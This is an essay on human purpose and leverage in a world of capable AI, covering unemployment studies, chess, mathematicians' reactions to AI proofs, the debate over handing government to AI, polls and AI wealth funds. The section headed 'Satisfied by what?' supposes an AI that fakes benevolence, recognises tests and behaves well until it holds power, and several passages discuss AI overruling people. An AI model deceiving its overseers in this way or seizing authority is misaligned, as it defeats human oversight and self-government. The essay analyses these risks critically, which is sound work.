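The most famous of these studies began in 1931 in Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile mill had closed. About three-quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment benefit. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that collected family budgets, school essays and diaries of how people spent the day, and watched the main street from a window. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice while walking down the street, and some men could barely say what they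 had done that morning. Library loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them and everyone had more time to read.

The villagers had also become very poor, so their apathy doesn't prove that people fall apart without work, though it is often taken as proof. The researchers sorted families by their state of mind and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for family size. Families they called unbroken had 34 schillings per adult, resigned families 30, despairing ones 25, and apathetic ones 19. Morale might have affected how families managed their money, but most lived on benefits they could do little to change. Poverty therefore probably explains much of the apathy.

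The women of Marienthal make it easier to separate the effect of losing tasks from the effect of losing money. Many had lost factory wages too, but their families still depended on them to feed the children and run the house on almost nothing. They walked down the street faster than the men and stopped less often. Even so, some of them wanted the factory back for the companionship as well as the pay.

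A much later experiment separated the effects of work and money. Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive simple paid work, a weekly payment of the same value, or neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than money alone, and 66% of those given work were willing to continue for a time without pay. This is the best evidence here that people can lose something important even if their income is safe. It is also mildly encouraging about the value of artificial purposes, since the researchers created the jobs. But the participants lived in a camp with very little else to do, and the work may have given them status and company as well as a purpose.

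### Lottery winners and pensioners

Lottery winners get money without losing their work, and they mostly keep both. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish winners with similar players who had won less, so that only luck separated them. Winners earned about 11,000 kronor less a year for every million kronor they won. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed players between five and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

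These results count against the idea that unearned income ruins people. They are much weaker evidence about redundancy, because the winners still had employers who wanted them and could choose to keep working.

Retirement comes closer, since most pensioners do stop working, and its effects vary. In 2005 the Dutch government temporarily offered older civil servants better terms for early retirement, and Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2017) estimated that men who retired because of the offer were 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within five years. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018), by contrast, found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when many of them claim a state pension and stop work. Losing one's work evidently isn't always harmful, and the effect probably depends on what the work was like and what replaces it.

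Status affects how satisfied people are with life without a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed Germans over many years and found that people who went from unemployment to retirement became more satisfied with their lives, while satisfaction changed little among people who retired from a job. The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, and the researchers allowed for changes in income, but once they retired, nobody expected them to work any more.

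If AI made everyone redundant, nobody would carry the stigma that these Germans escaped, which is a reason to expect less misery than unemployment causes now. But pensioners can look back on decades when people needed them, unlike someone who was 20 when the last jobs disappeared.

### Why chess survived its computers

Chess players have lived with superior machines since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The gap has since become enormous. Chess ratings predict a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

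expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2882, and the best programs rate around 3600. With that gap, he could expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games against one of them. This is a rough estimate, because programs' ratings come mostly from games against one another.

People play chess more than ever. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022. The pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess player account for part of this growth, and many of those members rarely play. Still, Amodei's view fits chess well, because spectators want to see which person wins and players want to beat the person opposite them.

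Human competition in games such as chess still works because players ban computer help. In correspondence chess, where the international rules allow it, nearly all top games end in draws. But the ban isn't enough for everyone. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to a computer, and said that even the best human player would face something that could not be beaten.

Chess also has an advantage over most work because players can start a new game, even after a computer has found the best move in a position. A mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem loses that chance if a machine proves it first.

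### The mathematicians of 2026

During 2026, AI systems began to take many of those chances. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that 25 Fields medallists responded in September, about a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that solving them was only ever "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that rapidly producing true-or-false answers could destroy that understanding.

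They also mention that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. Those problems are already artificial purposes in Bostrom's sense, like getting a golf ball into a hole. But a doctoral student's problem has usually had to provide good practice and also lead to a new result that might get her a job. AI can make that result worthless to her career even if the practice remains as valuable as before.

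Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that human understanding has a practical use too. People who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask a machine for answers. This is a good reason to keep training mathematicians for now. But this reason gets weaker as AI systems get better at working out what their users need, so it can't guarantee mathematicians a purpose in Bostrom's solved world.

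The declaration is mostly by people with secure careers. Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed people who don't have such careers yet. Their questionnaire was first meant for their own department but spread to nearly 60 institutions, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). It drew 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). The figures below come from DeepTech and Romero, and the last column is an interpretation.

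| Answer | Share | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent post will be harder to get | 76% | income and status |
| Worried that research money will move to AI companies | almost 70% | income |
| Less likely than before to stay in academic mathematics | about 70% | both |
| Would be "very unhappy" if AI solved their own problem | 32% | both |
| Less motivated to do research | 77% | purpose, partly income |
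| Would leave if only explaining AI's proofs remained | over half | purpose, partly income |

The questionnaire reached people through colleagues, and unhappy people had more reason to fill it in, so the shares may be too high for young mathematicians in general. The answers also date from before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is unlikely to have made young mathematicians happier.

Much of the distress concerns careers. One respondent asked why a university would pay a postdoc $40,000 a year if it could give a professor $2,000 of computing instead. DeepTech reports that about 17% of respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, largely because they fear falling behind. Older mathematicians with permanent posts have more reason to be cheerful. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic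 tool" for him at this stage of his career, but also worries about what it could destroy. He has already proved theorems under his own name, so his contentment may come from past achievements as much as from a safe salary.

Other answers are hard to explain by money alone. Asked why they chose mathematics, respondents most often said that they wanted to understand a subject deeply or to create and enjoy beauty. Solving problems came third. A career spent explaining AI's proofs would offer plenty of both understanding and beauty, so they might be expected to welcome it, but over half would rather leave. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind comes close to making the case for such work in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians have long relied on proofs too large for any one of them to absorb, and that a whole community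 might interpret what AI produces.

One of them compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but a person who has never climbed through the valley won't know why the bridge had to go there. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's claim that people value the way they reach a goal. It also suggests that they wanted the kind of understanding that comes from finding the proof themselves.

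Mathematicians could still look for proofs without machines, just as chess players still play without them, but the survey includes a discouraging example. A research group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, and they all agreed to solve it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete proof written by AI. Anyone who broke such an agreement could end the project for everyone, and no referee could make the problem unsolved again.

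*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) suggests judging mathematicians less by who published a result first and more by talks, oral examinations, mentoring and work with others. It also suggests respecting colleagues who avoid AI altogether. If universities hired by these standards, a young mathematician could build a career on understanding something well, even if a machine had proved it years earlier. That would help with income and status, provided somebody kept paying the salaries. A university could test how much of the trouble would remain by offering permanent posts for explaining AI's proofs and counting how many of those who had said they would leave turned one down.

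## Should humanity hand control to an AI that would govern better?

An AI that proves theorems better than any mathematician might one day also govern better than any minister. Some people who expect this think it should then be allowed to govern. The best-known defence of that view is *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) by Scott Alexander, the Astral Codex Ten blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

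Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that critics often confuse handoverism with a harsher view, successionism, and that Alexander separates the two. Successionism is the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverism is the belief that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism, and he finds handoverism plausible.

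Successionism has a few open supporters. The writer Ginevra Davis suggests in her essay "The Silicon Man" that humanity's purpose may be to build its successor. She compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main software. Elon Musk uses the same comparison, although Teslo says he first became interested in AI to fight the successionism of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Teslo has also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she doesn't think this view is common. A critic in The Nation (2026) claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley expects the age of biological humans to end, though people can expect this without wanting it. Someone who thinks digital minds would live better lives than people still needs a reason for people to make way for them, since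 the universe seems to have room for both.

### If a machine drives better

Handoverists start from the ordinary idea that whoever does a job best should do it. Their usual example, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, is the self-driving car. They argue that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or stop.

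Government can be seen as a service that keeps the peace, settles disputes, builds roads and pays pensions. Most people care more about how well it does these things than about who does them. If an AI could do them with fewer wars, fairer courts and no bribes, keeping human ministers would mean accepting worse service. Mills reports that people who think this way consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control once AI demonstrably prevents disasters and cures diseases better than any person.

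A hypothetical country loses 10,000 people a year to bad government, because of late flood warnings, clinics without medicine and police who take bribes. If an AI would cut that number to 2,000, each year of human rule means 8,000 more deaths, mostly of poor people whom the government never listened to anyway. A farm labourer there would gain a clinic and give up almost no influence, because she had almost none. Comfortable people who defend self-government on her behalf ought to explain why she should bear the harm of bad government.

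### From Kemalist AI to God

Humanity could hand over control to different degrees, and Alexander describes five versions. The table uses his names, and its descriptions are an interpretation of them.

| Version | What the AI would do | What voters could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Let elected politicians govern, but step in if they threaten the constitution | Decide anything that the AI doesn't consider a threat |
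| President Claude | Hold the highest executive office under human laws | Change the laws, and perhaps vote the AI out |
| Parliament of Angels | Make the laws, as a legislature of many AI systems | Choose or instruct the members, if the rules allow it |
| Night Watchman | Hold overwhelming force, but use it only to stop things like violence and theft | Run everything else |
| God | Arrange the world as it thinks best | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

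Kemalist AI may be less mild than it sounds, given the history behind its name. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and the army came to see itself as the guardian of his secular constitution. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and forced others out in 1971 and 1997. Between these interventions Turks voted on most things, but the officers decided what counted as a threat. In 1961 they hanged Adnan Menderes, a prime minister who had won three elections. When part of the army attempted another coup in 2016, crowds and loyal troops stopped it. Crowds couldn't stop an AI that controlled every tank, so this kind of handover might be as hard to undo as the fullest kind. Plan A ends in 2040 with the transfer of the nuclear missiles, which looks like a handover of this sort.

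Teslo thinks that Alexander prefers the God version. He writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and would prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI really is fully aligned, this is hard to fault, because any restriction could only make it serve people worse. If it is good for people to decide some things for themselves, the AI would leave those decisions to them, so it could choose to act as a night watchman without being ordered to.

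Zhou, who blogs as Tracing Woodgrains, is one of the fiercest opponents of handing control to AI. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Zhou half hopes that if enough people write about what they want, an AI given control might "hand the pen right back". People would have a great deal of effective influence under such an AI, because outcomes would change whenever their wishes did. But they would have no formal authority or leverage, so their influence would last only as long as the AI's good character.

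### Who chooses the destination?

A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. Governments make similar choices when they decide how much to spend on the old and how much on the young, or how much privacy to give up for less crime, and an AI's excellent safety record doesn't show which choice is right. If the AI asked people what they wanted and then did it, that would be automation. Handover begins when the AI may overrule them, as if the car could drive a woman to her mother's house when she had asked for the beach.

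In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone may give orders because they know better. A doctor may know that a man should stop smoking, but this doesn't entitle her to lock up his cigarettes. Supporters of handing control to an AI can answer that governments already coerce people, so someone has to be in charge, and it might as well be whoever governs best. Estlund's response is that people reasonably disagree about who is wise. A claim to rule by wisdom therefore needs a justification that the doubters could accept too, and the AI's supporters can't provide one just by citing their own confidence in it.

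Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come from, and what democracy would mean afterwards. Zhou's own answer is "I do not consent." Defenders can reasonably reply that hardly anyone consented to the government they live under. David Hume made this point in 1748, when he compared a subject who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who must obey the captain or jump into the sea.

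People who never agreed to a constitution can usually amend it, or at least vote out the ministers who govern under it, and so can their grandchildren. After a permanent handover to an AI, nobody could do either, and one company might have made the decision. A referendum would be much better, but it would still be odd for a narrow majority in one year to give away the authority of everyone who voted against it and everyone born later. A handover that lapsed unless voters renewed it every ten years would meet most of this objection, as long as the AI could be relied on to let it lapse.

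Zhou's main argument is that no person, group or AI has a single consistent will that another mind could work out and carry out. Each is a coalition of wills that struggle for control. No ruler can satisfy them all, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", and he thinks the losers are right to resist.

Suppose a country is split 55 to 45 over whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. If it decides by vote, the 45% can try to persuade another 6% before construction starts, and if they fail, they can still hope to win the next dispute. If an AI decided instead, it might give both sides a fairer and more patient hearing than any parliament would and also choose to flood the valley, but nothing the losers could organise would ever change the result.

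This objection is strong against an AI that settles such questions permanently, but weaker against one that keeps listening and changes course when opinion changes. Human politics also has permanent losers, such as small minorities whose support no party needs. And Zhou overstates when he says that everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first. George Washington gave up command of an army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797, when he could probably have kept both. People still remember this partly because it was so unusual, and a constitution that depended on such restraint would be a bad one.

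### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit provides an objection that applies even if the AI never does anything wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), he contrasted two ideas of freedom. In the first, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. In the second, which he traced back to ancient Rome, they are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose kind master lets him do what he likes is free in the first sense, but Pettit thinks he isn't free at all, because he acts only with his master's permission. He has to watch his master's mood and avoid saying anything that might spoil it.

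Pettit calls this kind of power domination, and he doesn't think all government amounts to it. A tax inspector interferes with people a great deal, but she doesn't dominate them if they can challenge her in court and vote out the government that sets her rules. Power dominates people when they don't control it. By this standard, a President Claude that voters could really dismiss might not dominate anyone, but Kemalist AI would dominate everyone even if it never interfered.

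Matthew Kramer thinks Pettit's view implies a loss of freedom where there is none. He imagines a gentle giant, much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could easily rule them but hates the idea and goes to live in a cave. The neighbours carry on as before, yet on Pettit's account the giant seems to have taken away their freedom just by existing. Kramer thinks freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a being who is practically certain to leave people alone doesn't make them less free.

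The example helps the defenders less than it seems to, because Kramer's giant stays in his cave, whereas an AI given control would govern. A better comparison would be a giant who ran the courts, owned the food stores and could overrule every village meeting, but was always fair. Even so, people who accept Kramer's view, unlike those who accept Pettit's, can reasonably regard domination by a reliably good AI as a small sacrifice to save 8,000 lives a year. No experiment would settle the disagreement.

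John Stuart Mill gave a more practical reason to refuse a good despot. He argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people under such a government would become passive, because nobody bothers to think hard about public affairs they have no prospect of affecting. Such people would also be poor at noticing if the despot changed.

Mill didn't apply this argument to everyone. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *On Liberty* he called despotism legitimate for peoples he considered backward, provided it aimed to improve them. Empires long justified their rule by claiming to govern people better than those people could govern themselves. Supporters of a handover can fairly say that colonial rulers were neither wise nor disinterested, while the AI would be both. But the rulers also claimed to be both, and mostly other colonial officials judged whether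 that was true.

### Satisfied by what?

Alexander's condition for handing over control is that people have determined an AI's alignment "to our own satisfaction". Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this. Zhou thinks perfect alignment is impossible in principle, which may be true but proves little, since human governments aren't perfectly aligned with anyone either. It is more useful to ask how much people can learn about an AI's alignment by testing it.

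Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their system is benevolent, and think there is a 10% chance that it is only pretending. A benevolent system passes every test. If a pretender can't tell tests from real life and gives itself away in one test out of 100, it has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500 tests in a row (0.99^500). The engineers' confidence after 500 passes should be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.007) ≈ 99.9%

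But a pretender that recognises tests, and behaves perfectly until it has power, passes all 500. Their confidence should then be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 1) = 90%

This is the confidence they started with, and another five million tests wouldn't raise it. They most want to know how the AI would act if it had final authority and nobody could punish it, but they can't test this without risking actually giving it that power.

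People can't verify politicians' aims either, but democracies limit the harm a bad leader can do. Terms end, courts can block orders, and officers can refuse to carry them out, and even a dictator eventually dies. An AI with final authority might face none of these limits. Its aims could be easier to check than a politician's, because engineers can copy it, run it thousands of times and examine its internal workings. If they could read its aims directly, they wouldn't need to rely on its behaviour, but the public would still have to take the engineers' word for it.

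### The risks of waiting

People who favor handing control to an AI are right that human rule is dangerous. The Second World War killed more than 70 million people, and the famine that Mao's government caused from 1959 killed tens of millions. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the world was lucky that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed it was a false alarm. It would be worth accepting a good deal of uncertainty to have an AI that permanently prevented such disasters.

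How much depends on what people would learn by waiting. Suppose that an AI on offer today has an 80% chance of being what it seems, and that 50 more years of research would raise this to 95%. Handing over to a bad AI is permanent. So is a catastrophe under human rule, which has a probability of *r* in each year of waiting. After a successful handover there is no further danger. The chance of a good outcome from waiting is then

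(1 − *r*)^50 × 0.95

| Yearly risk of permanent catastrophe under human rule | Good outcome if people hand over now | Good outcome if they wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 74% |

Waiting is better as long as the yearly risk is below about 0.34%. The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out two things. Counting the value of people deciding for themselves in the meantime would favour waiting, while counting the people whom the better government would have saved during those 50 years would favour handing over control. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would destroy humanity's future at about one in 1,000 over a century. That is far below the threshold, because most wars, however terrible, leave survivors who can rebuild and choose differently. People might not get that chance after a bad handover.

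The best reply from defenders of AI rule is that the alternative may be a few people commanding an obedient superintelligence, rather than anything like today's democracies. With good enough medicine, a dictator among them might not die. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, ordinary people might be much safer with one that refused to take part in a coup, like the AI in Plan A. This seems right, but it supports an AI that can refuse a tyrant's orders, not one that arranges the world as it sees fit.

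### What people expect without wanting

Many who foresee a handover don't defend it. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, said that his industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes more and more control of companies and governments (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball despises this consensus, which he said exists because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they approve. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

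*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that the organisations which have succeeded in recent decades are the ones that gave themselves over to the coming world of machines. In his view, an organisation ends up bringing that world about faster, whatever it originally wanted. Teslo quotes an employee of an AI company who said that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but who couldn't see any other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo has also met people in the industry who would like some outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves.

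Ball's evidence against inevitability is that displacement has been slower than people who believe in it would have expected. If somebody had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he argues, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness by now, and much more disempowerment in general. He is probably right about many of them, but he is guessing and doesn't cite any forecasts. His argument is also more about how fast displacement happens than whether it will. In some of the economic models, employment and wages hold up until automation is nearly complete. People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs, which may be happening to Anthropic's researchers as Claude leads a growing share of their work.

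Ball concedes that he could be wrong and gives a useful sign to watch for. If companies that AI runs by itself start to beat companies run by people, he thinks society may have to give up many "foundational tenets of liberalism". He also complained that the industry has thought hard about technology but hardly at all about institutions. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) gives his team the job of working out how a free society could be restructured to protect individual rights and agency.

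### How many insiders favour it?

No published survey measures how common handoverism is in the AI safety community. The figure people cite is Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the community outside AI companies holds some version of it, and that the proportion is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is an impression from conversations, and she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote the essay. The people she describes range from those who would welcome a benevolent AI ruler to those resigned to one.

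Williams later cited the same estimate as the share that "supports handover", which is a stronger claim. He had already concluded in October that handoverism was mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many members in AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has become too open to handing the future to AI. That may be true, but the level of support would depend heavily on how the question was worded. "Some version of handoverism" covers both an AI that blocks coups and one that arranges the world as it sees fit, and a person could welcome the first and be horrified by the second.

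### The argument of November 2026

On 25 November, a few days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Axios reported a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Its sources, unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, described a consensus among some employees that humans will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

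Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries built them first. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might come to lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* outlines one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. An Anthropic slide from 2023, which came to light in a lawsuit, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions, and a spokesperson told Axios that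 Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei wrote the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he thinks AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguishes giving AI the job of governing, which he opposes, from automating particular tasks. He thinks letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program is clearly desirable in many cases. He would consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to build more powerful AI by itself.

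The distinction is sound in extreme cases. Nobody loses self-government because a machine designed a drug. It is harder to apply to the cases in between, because a government's work consists largely of tasks. An AI could draft the budget, assess benefit claims, assign police patrols and review judges' workload, and each would look like automation to the ministry that adopted it. Anyone applying Amodei's principle would need to say at what point these tasks add up to governing. An AI that distributed a whole country's resources would surely be governing, even if it used human values to decide who got what.

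The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. People who reread them disagreed about what they show. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public and doubted that the company had ever formally approved the slide. He thought Axios had described a banal fact uncharitably, since anyone who lets an AI write code has given it some power to decide. He added that Jan Leike, another senior figure at Anthropic, also rejects the silent consensus. Williams doesn't believe the denial. He argues that readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, one of them is the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a handoff.

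Both readings fit the public evidence. A list of tasks that Amodei would give to AI isn't a plan to give up government, and someone can expect a handoff without favouring it. But one post on X, written within hours of a damaging story, isn't strong evidence of what a company will do. The views of its staff could matter more, but there are only anonymous reports about those.

Anthropic's rivals had made remarks that sounded like criticism of the company, though they didn't name it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Elon Musk was more fatalistic. He repeated his old prediction that people would be like pet Labradors to a superintelligence, although he has also backed technology to connect brains to computers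 so that humans can keep up.

Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. Amodei had a point about the slogans, but his own principle would need similar evidence. All of these companies are trying to build systems that can do more without people. They also compete for customers, and Anthropic's shares fell below their opening price that Wednesday, so each side had a commercial reason to make the other look dangerous or insincere. Mowshowitz suspects that most of the companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He makes the same objection to the limits that OpenAI proposes.

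### What the public says

The public has no difficulty answering this question. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll by the firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults, chosen to be representative, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. The Blue Rose rows below use Teslo's summaries of the questions, not the exact wording. The other poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, appeared in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

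| Poll | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose | Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| Blue Rose | An AI-run future | 67% view it negatively |
| Blue Rose | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Blue Rose | A world without work | 65% reject it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
| Blue Rose | Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| Blue Rose | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would |
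| Blue Rose | Having no superintelligent AI agents at all | 45% want this |
| AP-NORC | How important it is for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% say "extremely" or "very" |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development | 64% say "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Americans clearly dislike the idea of a handover, but the exact percentages mean less than they seem to. At least 9% of the Blue Rose sample (68 − 59) wanted humans to make all major decisions but did not reject a world run by superintelligent AI. Some may have been unsure, and others may have seen little connection between the questions. The AP-NORC question about human control doesn't mention any tradeoff, and most people will call a good thing important if they don't have to give anything up for it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026)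 compared five national polls from 2026, each with different wording, and found that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

None of these questions presents the handoverists' strongest case, which describes an AI that has governed a city well for ten years and says how many lives it has saved. Opinion might shift if people heard that case, or harden if they learned that they couldn't take the city back. A pollster could describe each of Alexander's five versions in a few sentences, say whether voters could reverse it, and ask which ones people would accept. A majority could easily accept an AI that blocks coups, while almost nobody accepts the God version.

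The Associated Press also interviewed some of the respondents. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, and that there wasn't really anything he could do to control it.

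## What could give people leverage that does not depend on their work?

A truck driver who feels he can do nothing about self-driving trucks still has some leverage in 2026, because shops would run short of food within days if he and his colleagues stopped work. Once the trucks drive themselves, he will need something else to withhold. Many proposals start by giving him money, which would replace his wages but give him leverage only if somebody powerful would lose by ignoring him. A government could save money by ending his dividend, without losing deliveries as a company would if it stopped paying its drivers.

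### Alaska's cheque and Norway's votes

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has sent nearly every resident a yearly cheque from the earnings. The constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't guarantee the cheque. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the cheques, which cut each one from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued and lost in 2017, when the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the cheques have to compete for funding every year with the state's other spending.

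Alaskans cared a great deal about this. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed letting the government spend the fund's earnings, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend. But the legislature mostly kept paying less than the old formula required, and the 2025 cheque was $1,000. Most of these voters didn't need the cheque to buy food, and many had jobs they could refuse to do. People who lived on such a payment would be in a weaker position. The fund's principal is still intact, probably because politicians can't spend it without asking voters to change the constitution.

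Norway's oil fund is worth around $2 trillion and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It covers part of the government's budget but pays no personal dividends. Its managers answer to parliament and vote the fund's shares at company meetings, so Norwegians have a small, indirect say in thousands of companies. In November 2025 the fund voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but Tesla's shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the vote.

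The fund can also exclude companies that break its ethical rules. That same month, parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, because the government feared they might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest American technology companies. The fund could have sold those shares, but its owners didn't want to because they relied on the returns.

### Half of the AI companies

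In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give Americans a far larger stake. According to his office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, and companies that also run other businesses would have to split off the AI part. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. A yearly dividend of 5% on $7 trillion would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

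Nobody could live on $1,000 a year, so for now the voting rights matter more than the money. Seven commissioners would hold the public's votes. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list that Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, they could block anything that needed a majority but couldn't pass anything alone. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal representation on the companies' boards, since boards make most decisions without asking shareholders.

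Individual Americans would have no vote in the commission's decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* emphasises how much power the members would have. Voters could influence them only through the president and Congress, so the plan would give the government leverage over AI companies without giving the public any new leverage over the government. A president with a friendly Senate might even use the commission to make the companies comply with the president's wishes.

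Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would also have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any fall in value, because the government would pay nothing for its shares. But a government that relied on $350 billion a year would still be hurt by losing it, and the Norwegian parliament's hesitation suggests how it might behave.

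A small government stake in an AI company could be worse than none, because it would carry few votes but still give the government a reason to protect the company. OpenAI has offered the government between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a public fund, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things.

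Public ownership of AI companies is popular nonetheless. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% support a 50% stake. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that President Trump was exploring government stakes. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. One obvious difference is that an AI company's owners could start a new company abroad and move the best people and models there, while an oilfield can't be moved.

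### The payment and the share

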